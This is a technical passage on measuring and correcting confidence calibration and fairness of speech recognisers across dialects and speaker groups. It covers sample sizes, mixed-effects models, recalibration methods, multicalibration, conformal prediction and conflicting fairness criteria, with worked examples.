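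The required number of speakers depends on how much individuals differ. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the standard formula for each of two groups:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between speakers, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real difference. With the usual $z$ values and a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a difference of 10 points in WER. The same formula works for each speaker's calibration gap. If those gaps also had a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 141 speakers per group.

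### What else differs between the groups?

A large, careful sample can still mislead if the groups differ in more than dialect. For Fair-Speech, the dataset behind several results in earlier sections, Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). The speakers responded in their own words to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, instead of reading set sentences. Wording could therefore differ between groups, and the comparison of nine models on Fair-Speech described earlier doesn't rule it out as a cause of the gaps between ethnic groups.

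Several people transcribed each recording, with instructions to keep colloquial words as spoken, until three versions agreed. An expert who checked 200 random transcripts found a word error rate of 1.47%. This is an average over all speakers, so the rate for one dialect could be higher.

The groups also overlap unevenly. Men made far more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, while women made more of the Asian speakers' recordings. Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech and at first got odd results. The error rate for men was about twice that for women. The recognisers did worse on people aged 31 to 45 than on any other age group, although voices change little in middle age. They also did slightly worse than average on native English speakers, but better than average on speakers of several other first languages.

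They then compared only groups that differed in one attribute, such as men and women of the same ethnicity, age, income and first language. The consistent differences by age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates with all three recognisers. Native English speakers had done poorly as a group because of the Black speakers in it, whereas nearly all native Mandarin speakers, for example, were Asian. The large gender gap in the first set of results was also at least partly a gap between ethnic groups.

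Recording quality and text need the same attention. Herron and colleagues removed recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise, and they checked how many non-standard words each group used. Whether to hold the text constant depends on the question. Having every group read the same sentences isolates pronunciation, but it leaves out part of what speakers experience if their group uses different words or grammar.

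They also removed speakers with extreme error rates, some above 100%, which is riskier for calibration. A rate above 100% means the recogniser inserted many words nobody said, and those words have confidence scores. Removing these speakers could hide some of the worst overconfidence, so a calibration study should report results with and without them.

### Regression with a term for each speaker

Matching groups on every attribute discards a lot of data. A mixed-effects model keeps it by estimating the effect of the group, the other attributes and the individual speakers together. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, use a version that predicts the number of errors in utterance $j$ of speaker $i$:

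$$\log(\lambda_{ij}) = \log(N_{ij}) + \mu_{f(i)} + r_i + \theta^{T}x_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of errors, $N_{ij}$ is the number of words spoken, and $\mu_{f(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group. The term $r_i$ is the speaker's own tendency to be misheard, which the model treats as a random draw, and $x_{ij}$ holds other attributes such as age or noise.

Including the speaker term greatly reduced false findings in simulations with two groups of 100 speakers and no real difference between them. Ordinary bootstrap intervals wrongly found a difference in up to 42.6% of trials, while the mixed-effects model did so in 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. Liu and colleagues also compared men and women on the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The ordinary bootstrap found that men had significantly fewer errors on one set (a ratio of 0.86)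 and significantly more on the other (1.34). With 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other, the mixed-effects model found no significant difference in either.

For one of Meta's recognisers on Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues report a plain WER of 5.1% for Hispanic speakers and 4.9% for Black speakers, but their mixed-effects model reversed the order, putting Hispanic speakers' error rate at 54% of Black speakers'. A plain WER counts every word equally, whereas the mixed-effects model describes a typical speaker, so a few Hispanic speakers with very high error rates could explain the reversal. In the same analysis, the recogniser made 39% more errors for men than for women. Each attribute was fitted separately, so the speaker term could not remove the influence of ethnicity on this gap.

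For calibration, one can predict whether each output word is right and use the recogniser's confidence $c_{ij}$ in word $j$ as the starting point:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \log\frac{c_{ij}}{1-c_{ij}} + \mu_{f(i)} + r_i + \theta^{T}x_{ij}$$

If $\mu$ is zero, the scores are right on average for a typical speaker in the group, and if $\mu$ is negative, the scores are too high. For the words that scored 0.90 in the clinic example, $\mu$ would be about +0.25 for group A (92% right) and −0.68 for group B (82% right), ignoring differences between speakers. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for dialects.

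### Overlapping groups

A recogniser could be calibrated for women and for AAE speakers but not for women who speak AAE. Checking every combination of groups soon leaves too little data for each one. Fair-Speech has 593 speakers, divided into seven ethnic groups, two genders, four age bands, three income bands and two language groups. That makes 336 combinations, with fewer than two speakers each on average.

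Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Petersen and colleagues studied a model that predicts reoffending by young people in Catalonia. They required at least 100 test cases per group, which left 41 overlapping groups. With 41 tests at the 5% level, about two would appear significant even if the model treated every group alike. The intervals were so wide that they supported almost no conclusions about fairness.

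Sutariya and Petersen's tools let evaluators set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. The tools compare each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, instead of comparing all pairs of groups, and apply stricter significance levels as the number of tests grows. Herron and colleagues merge small groups into an "other" category when necessary, but this can hide the people an evaluation was meant to find. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to name a few combinations in advance, test those properly, and treat any other differences they find as leads for a new study.

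### Training the same model twice

All the intervals so far describe uncertainty about one finished model. A claim that one training method gives more even calibration than another is also uncertain because training involves chance. A number called the seed sets the random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned the same speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed. The six versions had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on other audiobooks, but they differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice. The range was 4.68 points for Black speakers in Fair-Speech, although the bootstrap interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide. When the researchers enlarged a test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap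 interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds barely changed.

Inequality here is the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall rate. If two systems are each trained once, their inequality across ethnic groups must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what the random seed alone could cause. For example, if the first system has an overall word error rate of 10% and a gap of 5 points, a second with the same error rate would need a gap below 2 or above 8 points. This threshold comes from six runs of one kind of model, so it is only a rough guide. Training on 960 hours of more varied audiobooks greatly reduced the seed's effect on most measures, but only lowered the threshold for ethnicity to 0.28.

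The experiment measured errors, not confidence. If a group's accuracy changed by 4.68 points between seeds while its confidence stayed the same, its calibration gap would change by about as much. A clinic that buys one fixed model only needs to test that model, though it would need to test again after every update. A researcher who recommends a training method needs to test it over several runs with different seeds.

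According to the same work, Fair-Speech has no speaker identifier, which would rule out resampling by speaker. But Herron and colleagues averaged their results on this dataset by speaker, and it is unclear how both accounts can be right.

### Giving credit for leaving a blank

Some recognisers can mark a stretch of speech as unclear instead of guessing. WER gives no credit for this. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a score that does. For a reference of $N$ words,

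$$\text{RAS} = \frac{C - g_\alpha}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct words and $g_\alpha$ is the total cost of the errors. A wrong, omitted or inserted word costs 1, and each word covered by a placeholder costs $\alpha$. To set $\alpha$, the researchers asked 42 people to choose between transcripts with errors and transcripts with placeholders. The 980 choices gave a value of about 0.51.

If a recogniser gets 8 of 10 words right and 2 wrong, its score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Replacing both errors with placeholders raises the score to 0.70. If the recogniser also replaces one correct word with a placeholder, the score drops to 0.55, which is lower than if it had left the two errors in. A placeholder can also stand for words that the recogniser would otherwise have left out, which a word's confidence score cannot do.

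Huang and colleagues trained a small Whisper model with this score as the reward. On speech that mixes English and Mandarin, training raised the model's score from −0.11 to 0.48, while replacing low-confidence words in the original output raised it only to −0.07. Much of the gain came from better recognition rather than abstention. The share of correct words rose from 59% to 74%, and perfectly replacing every error in the original output would have raised the score only to 0.38.

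An evaluator could calculate the score for each dialect, though Huang and colleagues did not. These scores would show which speakers get more useful transcripts, but they would not measure calibration, because a group with lower accuracy scores lower even if the recogniser's confidence exactly matches its accuracy for that group.

### What a report should contain

In the preface to *Speech Language Models in Low-Resource Settings* (May 2026), the organisers of a workshop on speech models asked researchers to report calibration, abstention, and results by accent, dialect, recording channel and speaker group, not just average word error rates.

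In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) show why averages are not enough. When they trained a Dutch recogniser on artificially varied speech, its average word error rate for children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers fell from 44.6% to 39.3%. But when these groups spoke to a machine, their average distance from the best-served group grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points. They recommend reporting the median and standard deviation as well as each group's rate, and expressing bias as a ratio to the best group. The ratio works for error rates but not for calibration gaps, which can be zero or negative.

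The core of a calibration report fits in a small table. These invented figures are based on 500 output words per speaker and the same correlation of 0.02 as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 100 | 20 |
| Output words | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Mean confidence | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Calibration gap (95% interval, by speaker) | −0.5 points (−1.3 to +0.3) | +4.0 points (+1.7 to +6.3) |
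| ECE, samples of 20 speakers | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| Omitted words, per 100 spoken | 2 | 5 |
| Words sent to review at 0.85 | 10% | 15% |
| Errors left after review, per 100 spoken | 5.1 | 13.6 |

The table shows that the recogniser is overconfident for group B, that chance is unlikely to explain this, and that more than a third of B's remaining errors are omissions that no threshold could catch. The accompanying text should explain who transcribed the speech and under what rules, how the evaluator chose the groups, how the recordings differed, and which version of the recogniser produced the scores. It should also include the calibration curves and AUROC for each group. If the speakers consent, the evaluator can publish a file with each word's score, its mark and an anonymous speaker number, so that others can repeat the analysis with different groups or thresholds.

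## How can confidence be corrected for each group?

The simplest correction, called recalibration, adjusts the recogniser's confidence scores without changing the recogniser itself. A developer compares the scores with human transcripts of recordings the recogniser was not trained on, fits a formula that adjusts confidence to match accuracy, and applies it to every later score. This works for a single speaker group if the developer has enough transcribed speech from that group and the system can identify which speakers belong to it. Other methods handle overlapping or unlabelled groups, but few have been tried on accented speech.

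### A temperature for each group

Temperature scaling, which Huo and colleagues adapted for noisy recordings, divides the recogniser's raw scores by a number $T$. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the finished word score $c$, but they can do much the same with its log odds:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $q$ is the corrected score. In the clinic example, the recogniser scored 1,000 words at 0.90 and got 92% of group A's words right but 82% of group B's. The log odds of 0.90 are 2.20 and those of 0.82 are 1.52, so group B needs a temperature of 2.20/1.52, or about 1.45. The log odds of 0.92 are 2.44, so group A needs about 0.90. B's words now score 0.82 and A's 0.92, so both groups are calibrated for words that originally scored 0.90.

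With the receptionist's threshold of 0.85, all 200 of B's words now go to review, and the receptionist can correct the 36 errors among them. If the threshold is fixed, recalibrating has the same effect as applying a different threshold to each group's original scores. A corrected score of 0.85 corresponds to an original score of about 0.93 for B and 0.83 for A.

A single temperature can't correct confidence for each group, because it changes a given score in the same way whoever is speaking. Fitting it to all 1,000 words, 90% of which are right, gives a temperature of 1, which leaves every score unchanged. If each group had supplied half the words, accuracy would be 87% and the fitted temperature would be 1.16. Every word would then score 0.87, which is 5 points too low for A and 5 points too high for B.

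Temperature scaling also assumes a particular pattern of error. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so it lowers high scores and raises low ones. With a temperature of 1.45, one of B's words that scored 0.20 would move up to 0.28, although the recogniser may be overconfident about such words too. Platt scaling adds a second number, which moves all the log odds up or down:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

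With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.68$, a score of 0.90 again becomes 0.82, but 0.20 becomes 0.11. The developer can't tell which correction is right from words that scored 0.90 alone, and so needs transcribed words over the whole range of scores.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean lower accuracy. It replaces the scores with a rising series of steps that fits the results as closely as possible. If equal numbers of words scored 0.70 and 0.80, but 66% of the first set were right and only 62% of the second, it would merge the two sets and give both a score of 0.64.

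*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared these methods on image and text classifiers. For one image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A version of Platt scaling with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling on two sets of film reviews, but a developer with little speech from a dialect still has good reason to start with temperature scaling, the simplest method.

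Fitting one correction to data from all groups together can reduce overall miscalibration more than miscalibration within groups. On US census data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that isotonic regression fitted this way cut a measure of overall miscalibration by 64% and a measure of miscalibration within groups by 31%. Platt scaling fitted the same way made both measures several times worse, so a developer should check any correction on new data before using it.

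Huo and colleagues note that researchers have seldom applied temperature scaling to speech recognisers, and that the earlier attempts used clean speech. Researchers have done more work on calibration across languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English. Taking confidence from intermediate layers chosen for each language, instead of from the last layer, improved calibration, and temperature scaling improved it further.

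### Small groups

A temperature fitted to only a few transcribed words is unreliable. Suppose the clinic also has 20 words from a group C, all scored 0.90, and 14 of them are right. If 70% is treated as the group's true accuracy, the temperature should be 2.6. If 16 words had been right, it would have been 1.6.

A common remedy is to pull each group's estimate towards the pooled one. With $n_g$ words from group $g$, accuracy $a_g$ in the group and $a_{\text{pool}}$ overall, the estimate is

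$$\hat{a}_g = \frac{n_g\,a_g + k\,a_{\text{pool}}}{n_g + k}$$

This is like adding $k$ imaginary words with the pool's accuracy. If $k$ is 100, group C's estimate is 104/120, or 87%, and its temperature is 1.17. The estimate for a group with 5,000 words and 82% accuracy would hardly change. The developer can try several values of $k$ and keep the one that works best on speakers left out of the fitting. For speech, $n_g$ should be the effective number of independent words, not the raw count.

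Pulling estimates towards the pooled average makes the correction less accurate for the groups that need it. Most of the pool's words come from A, so the estimate for B, based on 200 words, would be 85% instead of 82%, leaving B about 3 points overconfident. Pulling B's estimate towards the average of similar dialects would do less harm, if the developer has data on any.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

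Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) don't change how a group's words rank by confidence, and isotonic regression can change the ranking only by creating ties. A reviewer who checks the lowest-scoring 15% of group B's words therefore finds the same errors after temperature or Platt scaling as before.

Correcting each group separately can change how words rank across groups. Before correction, a word from B with confidence 0.95 ranked above a word from A at 0.90. With the temperatures above, B's word drops to 0.88 and A's rises to 0.92. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of words would then check more of B's, where errors are more common.

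### Groups that overlap

People belong to more than one group, so separate temperatures for dialect and gender would give a woman who speaks B's dialect two different corrections. Multicalibration requires one set of scores that is calibrated in every listed group at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and an algorithm for achieving it.

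The algorithm divides the words into cells, each containing one group's words at one level of confidence. It finds a cell in which average confidence differs from accuracy by more than a set tolerance and shifts the scores in that cell by the difference. A shift for one group can miscalibrate another group that shares some of its speakers, so the algorithm repeats these steps until every cell is within the tolerance.

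Suppose the clinic's 1,000 words all have a score of 0.90 and come from four sets of speakers: 400 from women in group A (94% right), 400 from men in group A (90%), 100 from women in group B (76%) and 100 from men in group B (88%). The developer lists four groups: A, B, women and men. At the start, 90.4% of the women's words and 89.6% of the men's are right, so both groups look almost perfectly calibrated. If the algorithm always picks the cell where a shift reduces the squared error most, it takes four steps.

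| Step | Cell | Words | Old score | New score | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B at 0.90 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00128 |
| 2 | Women at 0.90 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.00064 |
| 3 | Women at 0.82 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.00036 |
| 4 | Men at 0.82 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.00036 |

Every score is now right, even for B women, whom the developer never listed as a group. Step 1 gave B's words a score of their own, so the later steps could treat B women and A women separately. Real scores are more mixed, so a developer who cares about B women should list them.

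To use the result on new calls, the system has to store the corrections and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. If a new word from a woman in group B had a score of 0.90, the corrections would lower it to 0.82 and then to 0.76.

### Why the procedure ends

Take a cell $S$ in which every word has the score $p$. Let $z$ be 1 for a right word and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\Delta$ be the cell's accuracy minus $p$. Shifting the scores by $\Delta$ changes the average squared error in the cell to

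$$E\big[(z-p-\Delta)^2 \mid S\big] = E\big[(z-p)^2 \mid S\big] - 2\Delta\cdot\Delta + \Delta^2 = E\big[(z-p)^2 \mid S\big] - \Delta^2$$

Correcting a cell lowers the squared error over all words by $P(S)\,\Delta^2$, where $P(S)$ is the cell's share of the words. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so if the algorithm corrects only cells where the reduction would exceed $\varepsilon$, it must stop in fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Because each step lowers the overall error, calibrating one group does not reduce the overall accuracy of the scores, at least on the calibration data.

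In practice the algorithm also rounds scores to a grid to keep the number of cells down, which can give back part of the gain. Allowing for this, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds for a version that stops when every group $g$ meets the condition

$$P(g)\sum_{p} P(p \mid g)\,\Delta_{p,g}^2 \le \alpha$$

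The condition multiplies each group's error by its share of the data, $P(g)$, so it is weak for small groups. With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.01, a dialect that supplies 1% of the words would pass however wrong its scores were. Keeping its typical error below 5 points would require a tolerance of 0.000025.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also worked out how much data is enough. Their bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data. It rises by a factor of 2.8 when the smallest group's share halves, and by a factor of 45 when the permitted error halves. These are worst-case figures, but they show that reducing the error takes far more data than adding groups.

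### Results on language models and other systems

Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on six sets of questions with four language models, including Mistral 7B. They first asked each model whether an answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence. They grouped the questions in two ways, by clustering similar ones and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involves mathematics.

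They compared the basic algorithm with an improved version that is less prone to overfitting. It corrects larger cells (for example, all of a group's scores below 0.6), fits a two-number formula like Platt scaling to each cell, and stops when a cell is too small or when error on separate data stops falling. They also tried a regression that adds one term for each group to the log odds. This makes average confidence match accuracy in every group, but not at every level of confidence.

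The table gives the squared error on the MMLU exam questions, and the squared calibration error on those about law and medicine.

| Correction | Uses groups | Squared error, MMLU | Calibration error, law | Calibration error, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.305 | 0.126 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy of each bin | No | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| Platt-style scaling | No | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
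| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.252 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| One term per group | Yes | 0.224 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Improved multicalibration | Yes | 0.225 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The basic algorithm had a higher squared error than either pooled method on all six sets of questions. The improved algorithm had a lower calibration error than pooled Platt-style scaling on all 16 topics, but often only slightly. Most of the improvement therefore came from recalibrating at all, and correcting by group added a little. Correcting by group would help more where the groups' errors are in opposite directions, as A's and B's are in the clinic.

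Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors of this kind within a single topic. They calibrated a Qwen model's confidence by topic, then looked at computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%. These seemed well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But where the model's written reasoning included a comparison of several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This example is based on fewer than 100 answers. Across four sets of questions, adding groups based on the reasoning to the topic groups reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%.

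Fedorova and colleagues fitted groups based only on the reasoning, without using topics, and these groups also improved calibration within topics. Similarly, grouping speech by noise, speaking rate or disagreement between two recognisers might correct much of a recogniser's overconfidence on a dialect without dialect labels, but I know of no test of this.

The largest use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which developers list features, such as age and country, instead of groups. The method trains a series of small decision trees that can split the data by any of these features and by the current score, so it can find miscalibrated regions without developers having to define them. It repeats this with the corrected scores until error on separate data rises. If the first round raises that error, it returns the original scores.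 In live comparisons at Meta, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86.0% of them.

A separate multicalibration step is not always worthwhile, because it uses data that could have gone into training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better calibration within groups than holding out data for multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that a separate step generally helped, but that some models already had little error to correct.

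### When nobody knows the speaker's group

A telephone system rarely has a record of a caller's dialect. A classifier could infer it from the voice, but its mistakes would weaken the correction. Suppose the classifier identifies 90% of each group correctly, and the clinic fits one correction to the words labelled A and another to those labelled B. The words labelled B would include 80 from group A, so accuracy for that label would be 85%. Words from group B's speakers would get an average score of 0.86, which is still 4 points too high, half as much as before.

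A learned confidence model doesn't need group labels, because it works from the recording and can respond to anything audible in a voice. Aggarwal and colleagues built one, called C-Whisper, from a copy of Whisper. They replaced the decoder's last layer, which normally chooses the next token, with one that gives a single score. They trained the model on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, using transcripts from the largest Whisper model with each word marked right or wrong.

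They made a small and a large version and compared both with Whisper's own token probabilities and with a separate confidence model of an established design. The table gives the AUROC on three of their nine test sets.

| Test recordings | Token probabilities | Separate model | C-Whisper, small | C-Whisper, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
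| Italian audiobooks | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |

Unlike rescaling, this changes how words are ranked by confidence, so it can help reviewers find more errors. The large version had the best AUROC on all nine sets, and it also ranked errors better than another company's recogniser did with its own scores. However, Aggarwal and colleagues reported only ranking measures and a measure calculated after recalibrating the scores, so their results don't show whether C-Whisper is calibrated. They also gave no results by accent, though many Common Voice speakers describe their accents. A confidence model trained on little speech in a dialect could be overconfident about it for the same reasons as the recogniser.

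Other methods identify the groups automatically. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, first trained a model to predict whether a recogniser would get an utterance entirely right. They searched the training data for combinations of features, such as gender and length of recording, on which the recogniser did unusually badly. They then retrained the model to predict which of these subgroups an utterance belonged to. The system needs demographic information only during training.

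On audiobooks, the model assigned 84% of utterances correctly when the options were the two hardest subgroups and "neither", and 69% with five subgroups. In a second test, on voice commands, the two hardest subgroups were defined by the length and content of the command, not by who was speaking, so a search like this may never find a dialect. The audiobook test set had only 40 speakers, and the voice command set had only 10. Koudounas and colleagues did not use the subgroups to correct confidence, but a developer could fit a temperature to each one. *MT-CC* (2026) does something similar for images by learning several temperatures and which kinds of image should share each one.

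### Choosing between recognisers by confidence

A developer can fine-tune a second recogniser on a dialect that the first transcribes poorly, run both, and keep the more confident transcript, rather than correct the first recogniser's scores. Gitman, Lavrukhin and colleagues did this in *Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models* (2023), using 18 hours of African American English (AAE) from the CORAAL interviews for fine-tuning and 22 hours from other speakers in the same collection for testing.

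| Recogniser | Word error rate, audiobooks | Word error rate, CORAAL |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.7% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuned on CORAAL | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Chosen by confidence | 3.8% | 8.7% |

The combined system kept nearly all of the gain on AAE and lost almost no accuracy on audiobooks. Part of the gain may come from learning the collection's recording conditions and transcription style, so the error rate on other recordings of AAE would probably be higher. Gitman and colleagues also tested accents from the British Isles. For Irish men, the word error rate fell from 20.7% to 9.2%, the same as with the fine-tuned recogniser alone.

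Taking the higher score would fail if the general recogniser were overconfident about AAE. Gitman and colleagues therefore used 100 utterances from each collection to fit a small formula that weights the two scores before they are compared. With their recommended score, which is based on how widely the recogniser spreads its probability, the method picked the intended recogniser for 94% of validation utterances in the CORAAL test, compared with 88% when the score was the product of the token probabilities.

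Choosing between recognisers for different dialects mainly reduces errors. It doesn't calibrate the remaining confidence scores, and Gitman and colleagues caution that their confidence measure may be poorly calibrated because they tuned it for choosing a recogniser. The method also needs a few seconds of speech before it can choose, and running another full recogniser for each dialect soon takes a lot of computing power.

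### Sets of answers instead of one score

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence score with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the clinic's telephone system chooses between ten requests and gives each a probability. For each of 999 past calls with known answers, the developer subtracts the probability of the correct request from 1. The 900th smallest result becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.80, the system lists every request with a probability of at least 0.20. If a caller's message gets 0.55 for "cancel", 0.35 for "change" and 0.06 for "confirm", the system asks the caller to choose between "cancel" and "change".

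As with pooled calibration, the guarantee is only an average over callers, so an overall rate of 90% can be made up of 92% for group A and 82% for group B. The simplest remedy is again to treat each group separately, and Mondrian conformal prediction does this by giving each group its own cut-off. If group B's cut-off were 0.95, the caller above would hear all three options. Group B's callers would then be offered the right option as often as group A's, but they would have to listen to longer lists.

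Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, extended this to overlapping groups and to groups that the system can only infer. They fit one regression with a term for each group, and a person can count as, say, 70% likely to belong to a group. In a test on US census data, they predicted income and aimed for equal coverage in 31 states without knowing which state a person lived in. They used 10,000 people per state to train the predictor and the group estimates, and another 4,000 per state to set the cut-offs. On average, their method kept coverage closer to the target than the other methods they tried.

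They varied the amount of calibration data in a second test, on toxic comments that mention religion, race and other attributes. With an average of 250 comments per group, a simpler method that ignored the attributes came closer to the target than the new method. The new method did better than the alternatives above 500, and its own results were best for groups with more than 2,000. Calibrating speech would take more data, because errors on words from the same speaker are related. If each speaker supplied 100 words and the correlation between their errors was 0.02, it would take about 15 speakers to provide as much information as 500 independent words, and about 60 to match 2,000.

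Bairaktari and colleagues did not test speech. Ordinary dictation would be harder than a list of ten requests because the number of possible transcripts is practically unlimited.

### What each method needs

All these methods need examples with known answers, which for speech means transcribed recordings. They differ in what else they need and in how closely researchers have tested them on accents.

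| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group known in use | Main assumption | Tests on accented speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt or isotonic for each group | Yes | Yes | New speech resembles the calibration data | None found for word confidence |
| Multicalibration | Yes, or related features | Yes, or related features | The listed groups or features capture the errors | None found |
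| Learned confidence model | No | No | Training covers similar voices | Common Voice, but not by accent |
| Subgroup discovery | Yes | No | The labelled features describe the hard cases | None by accent |
| Choice between recognisers | Yes | No | Confidence shows which recogniser fits | AAE and British Isles accents, word errors only |
| Conformal prediction by group | Yes | No, if it can be inferred | New cases resemble the calibration data | None found |

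The only accent-by-accent evidence that a correction improves calibration comes from voice identification, where balanced training helped with accents in the training data. For a speech recogniser, fitting a separate temperature for each group is the obvious first experiment, because it adds one parameter per group and a few dozen speakers may be enough to estimate it. If groups overlap, a regression with one term per group is a sensible next step. Full multicalibration is hard to justify until a developer has thousands of words from many speakers in each group.

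Any of these corrections can go out of date. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that recalibration needs fresh, representative data, and that further corrections may be necessary when conditions change. If a clinic fits its temperatures to interviews and then transcribes hurried phone messages, those temperatures may be wrong. The clinic would also need to fit new temperatures for a new version of the recogniser.

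Transcripts by people who know a dialect are expensive, so cheaper evidence would help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies whether incomplete or indirect labels can replace a clean calibration set. A clinic might use its receptionist's corrections as such labels, but only if someone also checks some of the high-scoring words. Otherwise the clinic would count every high-scoring error as a correct word.

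## Does equal calibration make a system fair?

Equal calibration does not make a system fair, because accuracy can still differ between groups. Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of group A's words right and 85% of group B's, and its average confidence matches its accuracy for both. Group B's speakers still get three times as many wrong words. People can see from the lower confidence scores that more errors are likely, but the scores don't correct any of them.

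Calibrated scores may not help to locate errors, as with the invented recogniser that scored every word 0.70. If every word from A scored 0.95 and every word from B scored 0.85, a reviewer who checked only words scoring below 0.90 would check all of B's words and none of A's. The AUROC would be 0.5 within each group, but if the groups supplied equal numbers of words, the pooled AUROC would be 0.64, only because B has lower scores and more errors. An evaluator who measured only the pooled AUROC could mistake this difference between groups for an ability to find errors.

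### Fairness criteria that conflict

The best-known dispute about calibration and fairness concerns COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that people with a high-risk rating reoffended at about the same rate whether they were Black or white.

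Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. For a speech recogniser, their three conditions would be:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Right words have the same average score in both groups.
- Wrong words have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal accuracy or the scores identify every error perfectly. To see why, let $a$ be a group's accuracy, $x$ the average score of its right words and $y$ the average score of its wrong words. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its accuracy, so

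$$a\,x + (1-a)\,y = a \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(1-x)$$

If right words have an average score of 0.96 in both groups, wrong words must average 0.76 in A and 0.23 in B. When accuracy differs between the groups, both averages can match only if right words average 1 and wrong words average 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal accuracy or nearly perfect scores.

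Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for decisions made with a threshold. In a recogniser, words that score above the threshold are accepted and the rest are flagged for review. Let $p$ be the share of a group's words that are right, $v$ the share of its accepted words that are right, $f$ the share of its right words that are flagged and $m$ the share of its errors that pass unflagged. Out of $N$ words, the recogniser accepts $p(1-f)N$ right ones and $(1-p)mN$ wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to right among accepted words is therefore

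$$\frac{1-v}{v} = \frac{(1-p)\,m}{p\,(1-f)}$$

and solving for $m$ gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$m = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-f)$$

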